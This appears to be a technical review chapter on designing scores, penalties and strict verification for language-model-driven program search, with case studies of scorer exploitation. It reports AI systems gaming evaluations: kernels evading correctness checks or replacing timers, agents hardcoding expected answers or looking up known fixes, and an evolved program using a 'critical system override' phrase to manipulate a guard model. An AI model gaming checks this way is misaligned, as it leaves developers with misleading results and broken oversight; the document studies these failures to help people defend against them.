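|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.3 | 0 of 5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Skips a case | 2.0 | 1 of 5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | −18 | 0.8 |
| Returns a constant | 50 | 4 of 5 | 49.2 | 46 | −30 | 0.2 |

With a weight of 1, both incorrect programs beat the correct one. With a weight of 5, the correct program beats the one that skips a case, but the constant program still wins by a wide margin. For the correct program to win, w must exceed the score gained by the violation divided by the penalty for it. That threshold is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 for the program that skips a case and 48.7/0.8, or about 61, for the constant program. If speed has no upper limit, no fixed weight is safe. Google Cloud recommends raising the weight substantially and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that violations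 make a solution invalid.

A developer can sometimes scale the score so that a safe penalty weight is obvious. Georgiev and colleagues looked for large sets of whole numbers up to N in which every pair satisfies a certain condition. The score was the set's size divided by N, minus the number of pairs that broke the condition. Since the first part can't exceed 1, a single bad pair cancels it, so any positive score means the set is valid. A set with two bad pairs generally scores better than one with ten, so the search can move gradually toward valid sets.

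The score in the last column of the table does much the same for speed. A program that fails any test scores only the fraction of tests it passes, while a fully correct program scores 1 plus its speed. This follows both pieces of Google Cloud's advice, because incorrect programs get partial credit for the tests they pass but none for speed.

Hard gates suit searches that try to improve a working program, because many mutations will still work and the search can rank those. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes such a search, in which only high-ranking correct programs return to the database. A gate is also right when a violation makes the rest of the score meaningless, as with the nearly collinear points. Soft penalties are better when valid candidates are rare, the distance to validity is measurable, and the penalty outweighs any score gained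 by breaking the rule. A developer can check whether valid candidates are rare by counting how many of the first hundred candidates in a trial run get the failing score.

One extreme case is the system in *Agentic Optimization* (Mashak and Schrum, 2026), which had language models choose and configure optimization algorithms. It offers three ways to enforce a constraint. A "penalty" subtracts 0.25r from the fitness of a candidate that violates the constraint, where r is the size of the violation relative to the limit. A "death" constraint gives that candidate the worst possible fitness, and a "hard" constraint prevents the algorithm from generating it.

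In one of Mashak and Schrum's tasks, the algorithms designed drug molecules that had to weigh at least 300 daltons, but random molecules in the encoding averaged about 90. A death constraint would have eliminated the entire initial population. Under the penalty, a 90-dalton molecule would lose 0.175 (0.25 × 0.7) and could still become a parent. Their baseline algorithms instead started with molecules built to meet the minimum.

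Many searches need a pass/fail gate and a graded score for different parts of the same problem. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, describes AlphaEvolve experiments on Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each square has a sign, plus or minus, and each candidate was a rule for pairing squares of opposite sign. Bérczi rejected any rule that failed to pair squares consistently on the test set, and scored the others mainly by how often the paired squares had opposite signs. A second problem required arranging vectors so that every column of a grid met a condition. Complete success was very rare, so he gave credit for each valid column. In his experience, a search without such a graded score tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes. He ran about ten experiments per problem but no controlled comparison.

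### Between a gate and a penalty

A standard rule in evolutionary optimization, often called feasibility-first ranking, needs no penalty weight. It ranks every valid candidate above every invalid one, valid candidates by the objective, and invalid ones by total violation. The last column of the table expresses this rule as a single number.

Even with a sensible rank, a nearly valid candidate may rarely become a parent. In that column, the correct program scores 1.5 points more than the one that skips a case. With FunSearch's formula and a temperature of 0.1, this lead makes the correct program about 3 million times as likely to be chosen as a parent. Once the population contains one valid program, the graded part of the score has almost no effect. A developer who wants nearly valid programs to keep becoming parents has to raise the temperature or reserve some parent slots for them.

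Chen, Long and Wang (2026) deliberately keep such candidates in *REFINE*. Their system evolves written instructions for a language model that closes false security alarms. The final instructions must not dismiss any real threat among 100 past alerts. Two of their four alert sets contained only eight or nine real threats, so missing one lowers the share caught by 11 to 12.5 percentage points. They argue that small edits to the text often cause such jumps, which makes penalty weights impossible to calibrate. They also argue that feasibility-first ranking discards promising instructions too early.

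REFINE first tests new instructions on a batch of five alerts and rejects any that miss a threat. It evaluates the rest on all 100 alerts and can keep them in the pool even if they miss some threats, provided no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one. At the end, a strict gate accepts only instructions that caught every threat, and if none did, human analysts handle the alerts. When Chen and colleagues removed both the gates and the repeated rounds of revision, only one of three runs produced acceptable instructions, compared with all three for the full system. The experiment doesn't show the effect of each change alone, and they didn't test the penalty or ranking methods they argue against.

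Giving rejected candidates a second chance has more direct support. *A2DEPT* (2026) describes a system that evolves optimization algorithms and adds back some candidates that its main selection step rejects. Without this feature, the gap to the best known solutions grew from 8.79 to 12.73 percent on a vehicle-routing problem and from 18.95 to 22.11 percent on a job-scheduling problem. One of the system's best algorithms, for a graph problem, descended from a rejected branch.

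Another option is to repair candidates before deciding whether to keep them. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) searches for programs that condense an agent's history into a short summary. The first program generated was feasible in only two of ten groups of tasks. The system evaluates each new program, has a language model revise it based on the results, and adds only the best version to the population. This gives a program several chances to become valid, but each program requires extra evaluations.

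A developer can also start with a lenient score and tighten it during the run. One common schedule treats any violation below a tolerance ε as zero and shrinks the tolerance over time:

ε(t) = ε₀ (1 − t/t_c)^p for t < t_c, and 0 afterward.

Here t is the number of candidates so far, t_c is the number at which the constraint becomes exact, and p controls how quickly the tolerance falls. With ε₀ = 0.2, t_c = 5,000 and p = 2, a program can initially fail one test in five without penalty. After 2,500 candidates the limit is one in twenty, and after 5,000 the program must pass every test. Raising the weight w during the run has a similar effect.

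Tightening the score makes old scores too generous, so the search has to update them or early candidates that were scored leniently will keep winning. If the database stores the score and the violation separately, the search can quickly recalculate the total. If the evaluator itself has changed, for instance to a finer grid, the stored programs have to run again, which takes about 33 minutes for 1,000 programs at 2 seconds each. There appear to be no published tests of tightening schedules in language-model program search, so the case for them rests on their use with older evolutionary methods.

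A graded score can also become less informative late in a run, even if its rules don't change. The system in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) passed performance through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens toward its upper limit. On a standard sigmoid, moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.23, while moving from 3 to 4 raises it by only 0.03. After about 900 candidates, differences in performance were so small that the other part of the score, a language model's ratings, gained influence. The designers intended this, but it would be a problem in a search that needs to distinguish between very good candidates.

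When the general score has to be lenient, hard gates can still block known exploits. Poudel and colleagues added one after two early runs produced policies that were supposed to discard most of a prompt's stored data but kept all of it. The evaluator now requires policies to retain exactly the budgeted number of items. Such a gate hinders the search very little because the requirement is easy to meet.

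### Evidence from ablations

No ablation published in 2025 or 2026 appears to directly compare pass/fail and graded scores in the same program search on an equal budget. The four-fix calculation explains why the difference in results could be large, but nobody seems to have measured it.

*From Search to Signal* (2026) comes closest to measuring the lost signal itself, in systems that also train the language model on the results of the search. The training compares candidates within a group, so a group whose members all get the same reward provides no signal. Rescoring the same recorded groups showed that a graded reward left fewer of them without a signal than one given only to candidates that entered the population. The paper doesn't claim that this improved later search.

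A related result suggests that reducing feedback to a single number also discards useful information. *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026) evolved programs with many interacting parts and told the language model which changes had affected which measurements. The system did 7.2 percent better than AdaEvolve, an earlier method, and typically reached AdaEvolve's final score after 31 of 100 rounds. In an ablation, linking changes with their effects and showing the model more measurements both contributed to the gain.

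Experiments on training models with rewards have compared strict and partial credit more directly, with mixed results. *Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (2026) tested three rewards for models that had to write working code and follow style instructions. The reward that gave credit for following instructions only when the code worked performed worst, because the code rarely worked early in training.

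In *Beyond Binary* (2026), however, rewarding the share of tests passed did worse than rewarding only the final outcome, especially on harder problems. Partial credit helped only after the researchers weighted tests by difficulty and kept large numbers of similar tests from dominating. *Agnostics* (2025) gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without errors but produced the wrong output. The model learned to earn this reward by writing programs that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string, and it solved fewer problems than the comparison model.

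The damage should be smaller in a search that leaves the model unchanged. Training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, while in a search a worthless program with partial credit mainly takes up parent slots, though it can take up many if the credit is easy to earn. For example, if 15 of 20 tests expect the answer 0, a program that always prints 0 scores 0.75 and ranks above a serious attempt that passes only 12. Scoring a few trivial programs before the search will reveal this, and the developer can then give those 15 tests less weight.

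## How much exploitation the cheap stage lets through

Scoring a few trivial programs in advance exposes only the flaws that a developer thinks to look for. The search then tries thousands more candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, which tend to be the ones the scorer overrates. Some were lucky, for instance because the random test inputs happened to suit them, while others exploit a flaw in the scorer. Scoring the leaders again on fresh random inputs usually separates the two, because lucky scores mostly fall while exploits keep scoring high. Candidates bred from the leaders can also inherit an exploit, but not luck.

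### Lucky scores and the optimizer's curse

Even a score that is right on average overrates the candidate it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). To see its size, suppose that each candidate's true quality Q and scoring error E are independent and standard normal. The cheap score is S = Q + E, which has a standard deviation of √2.

The highest of 10,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.85, so the top search score averages 3.85 × √2, or about 5.4. Since quality and error vary equally, a candidate's expected quality is half its score. The top scorer therefore has an expected quality of about 2.7, while the best of the 10,000 candidates averages 3.85. A candidate with a quality of 2.7 would typically rank around 30th by true quality.

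More generally, if the cheap score and true quality are normally distributed with correlation r, the winner's expected quality is r times that of the truly best candidate. Here r is 0.71. Averaging four independent scores per candidate would raise r to 0.89 and the winner's expected quality to 3.4, but would require four times as many scoring runs.

With this kind of noise, a larger search still finds better candidates. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 10,000 raises the winner's expected quality from 2.3 to 2.7, although its score rises by more. In a search loop, a lucky score does more harm if the database stores it permanently, because the candidate continues to be favored as a parent for the rest of the run. Periodically rescoring frequent parents fixes this.

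### Errors with heavy tails

That reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare. In *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) proved that if errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavy tail, the expected quality of candidates above a score threshold falls back toward the population average as the threshold rises. This is because an extreme score is then much more likely to come from a huge error than from high quality and a moderate error.

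Heavy-tailed errors can make a larger search do worse. If quality is still normal but the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a standard example of a heavy tail, the winner among 100 candidates has an expected quality of only about 0.06, and the winner among 10,000 has about 0.0006. With normal errors, the same increase in candidates would have raised the winner's expected quality from 1.8 to 2.7.

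*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extended the analysis to training a language model on a flawed reward. The reward models it measured, which are networks trained to predict human ratings, appeared to have light-tailed errors. There is less reason to expect light-tailed errors in program search when the score has no upper limit. For example, a program that skips the work can appear hundreds of times faster on a speed score. Taking the logarithm makes such scores look less extreme but doesn't change their order, so the same candidate still wins. Rejecting any score beyond what the hardware or a known theorem allows is more effective.

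### Earlier measurements with reward models and unit tests

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the cost of over-selection in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated one large reward model as the true judge and trained smaller ones on its ratings to act as cheap scores. As they selected harder, the cheap score kept rising, while the true score rose more slowly, peaked and, for the weaker cheap scores, fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gain in true score closely followed

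gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The constants α and β depend on the reward model, and the gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline. The distance d grows slowly, from 1.9 for 100 answers to 2.9 for 10,000, so picking from a fixed source of answers goes badly wrong only after many samples. A search loop can go wrong faster because each round starts from the previous round's winners.

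Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later observed the same pattern in methods that train a model directly on human preferences, with no separate reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang and colleagues proved that picking the best of n candidates eventually suffers from this problem as n grows, and designed a more cautious selection rule that avoids it.

Pass/fail tests have a different limit, which Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described in *Inference Scaling fLaws*. They studied the common practice of having a model rewrite a program until it passes a set of unit tests. If a share p of its programs are correct, and the tests accept all of those plus a share f of the incorrect ones, then an accepted program is correct with probability

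p / (p + (1 − p)f).

More attempts can't raise the probability that an accepted program is correct, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If 5 percent of wrong programs pass (f = 0.05), an accepted program is correct 83 percent of the time when the model gets one program in five right, but only 2 percent of the time when it gets one in a thousand right. False passes are therefore the biggest problem in searches for rare solutions. Stroebl and colleagues also found that if a wrong program does some harm, the best number of attempts can be below ten.

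### How an exploit takes over a population

These results are about picking from candidates that don't breed. Breeding can turn a rare exploit into the norm within a few generations, as the following example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that 0.1 percent of the first generation exploits the scorer. Exploits always rank in the top tenth, and only the top tenth breeds. An exploit passes its flaw to 80 percent of its offspring, and 0.1 percent of the offspring of other parents develop the flaw on their own. If exploits make up a share x of one generation, they make up b = 10x of the parents, up to a maximum of 1, and their share of the next generation is

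0.8b + 0.001(1 − b).

| Generation | Exploits among all candidates | Exploits among parents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 3 | 7% | 73% |
| 4 | 58% | 100% |
| 5 | 80% | 100% |

The share of exploits stays at 80 percent from then on. The other 20 percent of candidates also descend from exploits, because every genuine line has died out. If the running example's 10,000 candidates came in five generations of 2,000, the first would contain two exploits and the last 1,600. Fifty finalists from the top tenth of the last generation would all be exploits, so a strict check would reject them all. Finalists from earlier generations might include genuine candidates, but those would have had only a few rounds to improve.

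As long as exploits are rare, their share grows each generation by a factor of about 8, which is the chance of passing on the flaw (0.8) divided by the fraction of candidates that breed (0.1). If half of all candidates bred, the factor would be 1.6, and exploits would need about 13 further generations, instead of 4, to reach 80 percent. Splitting the population into separate groups also slows the spread, but doesn't stop it in FunSearch, which regularly replaces its weaker groups with copies of the best programs from the stronger ones.

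No one seems to have published measurements of how common an exploit becomes over successive generations of a program search. The closest parallel comes from reinforcement learning, where training also reinforces exploits. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes models trained on programming problems with a weak test. Without strict checks, hacks made up 53 percent of the model's answers in the last ten training steps. In one experiment, strictly checking a random third of the answers that passed the weak test, and penalizing the hacks this found, still left hacking at 36 to 52 percent.

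### A protein search beyond its training data

Published evidence of exploitation is either a rate or a score gap. A rate is the share of candidates that exploited the scorer, so someone has to examine the candidates and decide which ones did. A score gap is the difference between a cheap score and a stricter one. It's easier to measure, but it can also come from luck, ordinary bugs and changes in what the score measures. The 53 percent in the training experiment is a rate, while Gao and colleagues' curves show score gaps.

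In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a very large gap between predicted score and measured fluorescence in an experiment on green fluorescent protein. They trained a surrogate on sequences close to the natural protein, froze it, and used it to guide a search over a much wider range of sequences. As the search moved away from the training data, the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

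Luck alone is unlikely to explain the fall in true quality. In the normal-error example, the winner's true quality still rises with harder selection, just more slowly than its score. The fall suggests that the surrogate was systematically wrong about the sequences the search preferred. Liu and colleagues use the experiment to motivate their own system, which keeps updating its surrogates, and they describe the setup only briefly. The experiment shows that a frozen surrogate can badly mislead a search, but not how often this happens.

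### Leaky verifiers and gullible language models

Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their AlphaEvolve experiments, in which the search found loopholes instead of genuine solutions. They attribute this to verifiers that check a condition only at sample points, as with the false integrals described earlier, and to unreliable answers from cheap language models, as in two experiments with games.

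In one game, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and they could pay to question a language model that had been given it. Scoring each program took hundreds of model calls, so the mathematicians could afford only a very cheap model. They told the model never to reveal the function, but some programs phrased their questions in ways that got it to include the formula in its reply. The ranking among the top programs then depended on how quickly they extracted the answer. Restricting the model to "yes" or "no" worked better, but its answers were often wrong.

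The other game was a logic puzzle with three guards, one who always tells the truth, one who always lies and one who does either depending on the question. A program could ask two questions before choosing a door, and a perfect strategy would always win $110. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but that strategy averaged only $83 because the cheap models playing the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Later programs tried simpler wording and then manipulation. The program that scored $110 broke the rules of the puzzle by telling the guard that a "critical system override" required it to answer truthfully.

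The mathematicians don't report how many of their candidates were exploits, so these cases don't show how common the problem is.

### Three failure modes in a sofa problem

Georgiev and colleagues give a more detailed record for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest body that can pass through a corridor with two right-angle turns, one sideways and one upward. AlphaEvolve proposed a path, and the evaluator removed every part of a block that would leave the corridor as the block moved along that path. The researchers confirmed a volume of at least 1.81.

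Tang (2026), in *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem*, improved on this with numerical optimizers and no language model. The cheap score divided the block into cells 0.01 units wide and checked each cell's center at 100 positions along the path, which took 0.4 seconds. The strict check, Georgiev and colleagues' certification program, covered the whole motion on a grid with 0.002 spacing and took about 27 minutes, roughly 4,000 times as long.

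Tang's first search started from a hand-designed path and scored 38,336 candidates. The winner improved on that path by 0.0138 on the 0.01 grid but by only 0.0033 on a grid twice as fine. About three quarters of the apparent gain came from details that improved the score only on the coarse grid.

Tang's second search used a mixed-fidelity score. Each round rated 32 candidates with the cheap score, then rated the top eight again with a finer score that was 60 times slower. The new ranking determined how much each of the eight influenced the next round. Halving the grid spacing lowered the winner's volume by 0.0069, a drop 39 percent smaller than the first winner's 0.0113. The hand-designed path lost only 0.0007, so the mixed-fidelity score reduced the exploitation but left much of it. One likely reason is that the second search started from the first one's winner.

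Tang then tried to improve paths by gradient ascent, which repeatedly nudges a path in the direction that raises the score. Three things went wrong:

1. **A stale list of positions.** The score checked positions interpolated between the path's control points by a rule fixed at the start. The optimizer moved the control points about 30 percent farther apart, so the score checked fewer positions than the new path needed and missed collisions. It reported a volume of 1.890, but recalculating the positions gave 1.841. Tang fixed this by updating the rule every 25 steps or 45 minutes.
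2. **A penalty that didn't notice stretching.** The natural penalty counts how many positions the path needs, but a whole-number count gives gradient ascent no direction to follow. A simple smoothed count failed too. For a 10 percent stretch, the true count rose by 47 percent and the smoothed one by only 4 percent, below the 5 percent alarm level. Tang switched to a closer approximation of the count and kept the exact count as the final test.
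3. **Gains that depended on the grid.** With the first two problems fixed, a run on the 0.01 grid gained 0.0040, but 87 percent of that disappeared on a grid twice as fine. Tang then optimized on the finer grid and checked the result on one that was finer still.

Smoothing the score for gradient ascent created another problem. With one setting, the smoothed volume had a rank correlation of −0.94 with the real volume along the optimizer's path, so the body shrank as its score rose. A sharper setting raised the correlation to about 0.97.

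The final run's volumes show how misleading the coarse grid had become.

| Grid spacing | Starting path | Final path | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.8926 | 1.8828 | −0.0098 |
| 0.005 (used for the search) | 1.8813 | 1.8898 | +0.0085 |
| 0.0025 (used for the audit) | 1.8824 | 1.8879 | +0.0055 |

A search on the coarse grid would have rejected the best path in the project. The strict check matched the results from the finer grids and raised the certified volume from 1.8310 to 1.8355.

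A fast setting can also be too strict. The certification program splits a motion into short shifts and rotations and keeps only the points that stay inside the corridor throughout all of them. When Tang reran AlphaEvolve's published path with steps of up to 0.05 units and 1 degree, the program certified a volume of 1.7701. With steps of up to 0.005 units and 0.05 degrees, it certified 1.8179. The longer steps strayed farther from the smooth path and cut away parts of the body that would have fit. Georgiev and colleagues had estimated the best earlier design at 1.7699, so the faster setting would have hidden almost all of AlphaEvolve's improvement.

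These are all score gaps from a single problem. They are useful because Tang traced each one to a specific cause and measured how well the fix worked.

### Exploits in searches for faster GPU kernels

Most of the published exploitation rates come from work on kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The cheap stage usually compares a kernel's output with a reference on random inputs and then measures its speed. The best-known failure is the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search that the company Sakana AI presented in February 2025, claiming it produced kernels 10 to 100 times faster than standard PyTorch code. Outside users soon found that some results didn't hold up, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

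In *KernelAudit*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) later audited 229 kernels released from that project. Of these, 120 failed, 94 passed and 15 were inconclusive. The audit required each kernel to do its main computation itself, and 93 kernels broke this rule by calling a standard library. The original system's instructions had not generally banned such calls, so the failures don't show that half the kernels cheated. Only 35 kernels, or 15 percent, gave wrong outputs in the audit's tests, and some of those may have had ordinary bugs.

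Li and colleagues also tested six validators from other kernel projects on this collection and a second one. Of the kernels that each validator accepted and the audit could decide on, 56 to 71 percent failed the audit. Estimates based on independent human reviewers, who allowed declared library calls, were 44 to 52 percent. A stricter numerical tolerance wouldn't catch a kernel that delegates its work to a library, because the output can be identical. Across all the collections in the study, each validator also rejected 5 to 12 percent of the kernels that passed the audit.

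Exploits appear even without a search. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the 250 problems of KernelBench, a standard test, and kept the fastest correct kernel out of five attempts at each. One problem asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The test inputs were never negative, so a kernel from GPT-5.5 that returned them unchanged passed and appeared 374 times as fast as the reference. To catch such shortcuts, the researchers added inputs that were negated, tripled or divided by 100.

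For GPT-5.5, the average speed relative to PyTorch fell from 1.43 under the standard protocol to 0.88 under the stricter one. Much of this drop is unrelated to exploits, because Zhang and colleagues used new inputs and also let PyTorch use a faster arithmetic mode. On problems that combine several operations, the faster baseline alone cut the ratio from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85. But on single operations, the new inputs cut it from 1.37 to 1.17.

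KernelBench also uses a fixed error allowance, 0.01 for low-precision numbers, so a kernel can return zeros and pass if all the correct outputs are smaller than that. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes two kernels that passed because of the allowance without doing the required computation. Nobody had optimized them against the test. The kernels made no forbidden library calls, so a checker that looks for such calls did not flag them.

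*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) gives the clearest exploitation rate for agents that repeatedly try to improve kernels. Automatic checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total. The most common exploit, found in 6.4 percent of all submissions, was computing at lower precision than the task required. Another 3.3 percent replaced functions such as the timer, 2.5 percent moved work to where the timer didn't record it, and 1.6 percent saved the correct output during the correctness test and returned it during the speed test. The true rate could be higher or lower, since automatic checks can miss exploits and flag legitimate kernels. Even so, the 0.1 percent starting share in the takeover example looks low for kernel searches.

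Requiring custom code can itself lead to exploits. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack from training a model to write GPU kernels. In one, the program called the standard routine and then passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. In another, custom kernels added zero or multiplied by one. The outputs were correct, so only a check on how the program produced them could have caught these hacks.

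### Coding agents under standard and strict conditions

In coding benchmarks, the rate of exploitation depends on the test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, gave three coding agents programming problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. On 145 problems with sound tests, the agents wrote the expected answers directly into their programs in 0 to 2.1 percent of cases. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions, they did so in two to four cases. Coding benchmarks test single agents, so they can't measure how an exploit spreads through a population.

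Nine problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference is large and has a plausible explanation. One test accepted only the pair (20250126, 1), although any positive whole number was valid in the first position. An agent was very unlikely to pass that test without copying the answer. Tests that reject good solutions can therefore also encourage exploits.

Gabor and colleagues hid 30 percent of the test cases for each problem, up to ten. Three solutions that relied on shortcuts still passed all the hidden cases, because those cases came from the same set as the visible ones and the set had little variety.

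*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports both a rate of exploitation and a score gap for the same agent. The work comes from Cursor, which sells coding tools and has its own coding model and benchmark, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge public benchmarks. SWE-bench Pro asks agents to fix real bugs in public software, and agents can find many of the fixes online. A language model reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting and judged that the agent had looked up the fix in 63 percent of the successful ones.

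Jain then removed the software's edit history and blocked most internet access. The agent's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than one point. The size of these drops depended on the prompt. Attempts to hack became more common when the prompt included an instruction to keep working without stopping, which is close to what a long search requires.

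The exploitation rate and the score gap for Opus 4.8 are very different. If 63 percent of its successes used a known fix, those successes account for about 55 of its 87 points, yet its score fell by only 14 points under the stricter conditions. The agent could apparently have solved about three quarters of the problems where it used a known fix without looking up the answer, assuming that the restrictions blocked nothing else it needed. The score gap can therefore be small even when exploitation is common, if the exploit is just the easier route. In a program search, that would leave the developer with finalists that score well but contain little new work.

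## Picking finalists and verifying them

Ranking all candidates by cheap score and sending the top of the list to the strict check can fail after a long search, because exploits may fill the top of the list. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited the leading programs from 600 logged program searches. In one run on a scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Strict checks on the top 50 would have rejected all of them and revealed only one flaw.

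### The procedure

A developer can avoid most of that waste by working in this order:

1. Freeze the search. Stop generating candidates, save every candidate with its code and scores, and write down what a finalist must achieve to pass.
2. Remove near-duplicates. Run the leading candidates on the same inputs and keep one from each set that behaves identically.
3. Group the remaining candidates by method, for instance by the algorithm they use or the run that produced them.
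4. Take finalists from several groups, and from lower score levels as well as the top.
5. Run the strict check on each finalist.
6. Record why each rejected finalist failed.
7. Estimate the winner's quality on data that played no part in choosing it.

In *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026) evolved programs that divide a 5G cell's radio capacity among services. Before the search began, they fixed the prompt, declared their success criteria and held out a set of simulated channel conditions. The system archived the code and score of every valid program, and the final choice came from the whole archive, not just the last population.

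Comparing programs' outputs is a more reliable way to remove duplicates than comparing their text, which would have kept all 69 exploits because they were distinct programs. A large block of identical scores at the top is a warning sign. In the run with the 69 exploits, more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

Separate runs make useful groups because they share no ancestors, although they can still find the same flaw. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved pipelines of small language models that write code, then retested the leading pipelines. The one that did best on the retest did not come from the run with the highest search score, so a developer who kept only that run would have missed it.

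### How many finalists to check

Suppose each finalist is genuine with probability q, independently of the others. All K finalists fail with probability (1 − q)^K, so the chance that at least one is genuine is

1 − (1 − q)^K.

To reach a chance c, the developer needs K = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − q) finalists, rounded up. With q = 0.2 and c = 0.95, the formula gives 13.4, so the developer needs 14 finalists. The last column of the table uses the 10-minute strict check from the running example.

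| q | Finalists for a 95% chance | Finalists for a 99% chance | Machine time for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 | 50 minutes |
| 0.2 | 14 | 21 | 2.3 hours |
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 | 4.8 hours |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 | 9.8 hours |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 | 50 hours |

For small q, a 95 percent chance requires about 3/q finalists. The 50 finalists in the running example are enough if q is at least 5.8 percent.

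The value of q varies widely between systems. In the audit of GPU kernels, 29 to 44 percent of the kernels that a validator had accepted were genuine by the audit's rules, which would call for six to nine finalists. *QED* (2026) describes a system that writes proofs for open mathematical problems and has a language model check them. The checker accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts later accepted all 17. With a sample of only 17, the true rate could still be as low as 84 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

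The formula overestimates the chance of success when finalists share an exploit. Suppose 10 exploits outscore 100 genuine improvements. Because 91 percent of the 110 candidates are genuine, the formula predicts that ten finalists will almost certainly include a genuine one. But the ten highest-scoring candidates are all exploits, so they all fail verification. The eleventh would have passed, and two finalists picked at random from the 110 would have included a genuine one 99 percent of the time.

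Spreading finalists over groups helps because an exploit often affects a whole group. Suppose a share e of the groups rely on an exploit and contain nothing genuine, while each finalist from any other group is genuine with probability r. With g groups and m finalists from each, the chance of at least one genuine finalist is

1 − [e + (1 − e)(1 − r)^m]^g.

If e is 0.5 and r is 0.4, each finalist has a 0.2 chance of being genuine, but the result for 14 finalists depends heavily on where they come from.

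| Groups | Finalists per group | Chance that at least one is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 50% |
| 2 | 7 | 74% |
| 7 | 2 | 93% |
| 14 | 1 | 96% |

With only one group, the chance can never exceed 50 percent, however many finalists the developer checks.

If the strict check takes little enough compute, a developer can apply it to every candidate that would set a new record. Oved and colleagues went through each run's candidates in order of appearance and reran a program only if its score would beat the best score that had already passed. That took about six reruns per run, compared with 200 to check every candidate.

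### What makes a check strict

Five kinds of check are common, and each has gaps.

| Check | What it establishes | What it doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic | The equations or inequalities hold, with no rounding error | Whether they are the right ones for the problem |
| Exhaustive enumeration | A claim holds in every case within a finite range | Cases outside the range, and bugs in the code that lists them |
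| Fresh inputs | A program works on inputs that the search never used | Kinds of input that the fresh set lacks too |
| Formal proof | The theorem, as written, follows from the axioms | Whether the written theorem says what people intended |
| Expert reading | The argument convinces a specialist, who can also judge whether it is new | Errors that the specialist misses |

The brute-force check of the evolved MAX-k-CUT gadgets is an example of exhaustive enumeration. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari instead tested programs on fresh inputs, the sealed channel conditions. They measured how much each program closed the gap between a simple baseline and a reference policy that is given the true state of the channel. Evolution from an existing program closed an average of 51.0 percent of the gap, evolution from scratch 32.1 percent, and prompting without feedback 16.3 percent.

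Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also ran an evolved program on real 5G equipment, in a smaller version of the problem. When one service's signal faded too far to meet its target, the program released that service's capacity. Traffic without a guaranteed speed then reached 228.6 megabits per second, compared with 158.2 under the best fixed allocation. The hardware test is more realistic than a simulation, but each program ran only once under each condition, for about two minutes.

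Formal proof is the strictest check on reasoning, so its main weakness is that the statement being proved may not match the intended one. *OEIS Open* (2026) is a benchmark of conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, translated into formal language. It warns that some translations are probably wrong and that wrong ones are likely to be easier to settle, so a search would tend to find them. For example, if 2 percent of the statements were wrong, and a system could settle half of those but only 2 percent of the correct ones, about a third of its results would concern wrong statements. The problem may be smaller in practice. The paper cites an earlier project in which humans reviewed all 44 conjectures that an AI system had resolved and found no translation errors.

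Sometimes even the original problem is ambiguous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains a proof that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle produced in Lean. At the time, the published statement was vague, and nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Lean could confirm the proof but could not determine which interpretation was right.

A correct proof may also repeat known work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted entries in a public wiki of AI results on Erdős's problems. About 60 came from AI with little human involvement and had no known counterpart in the literature. For about 25 more, someone later found comparable published work.

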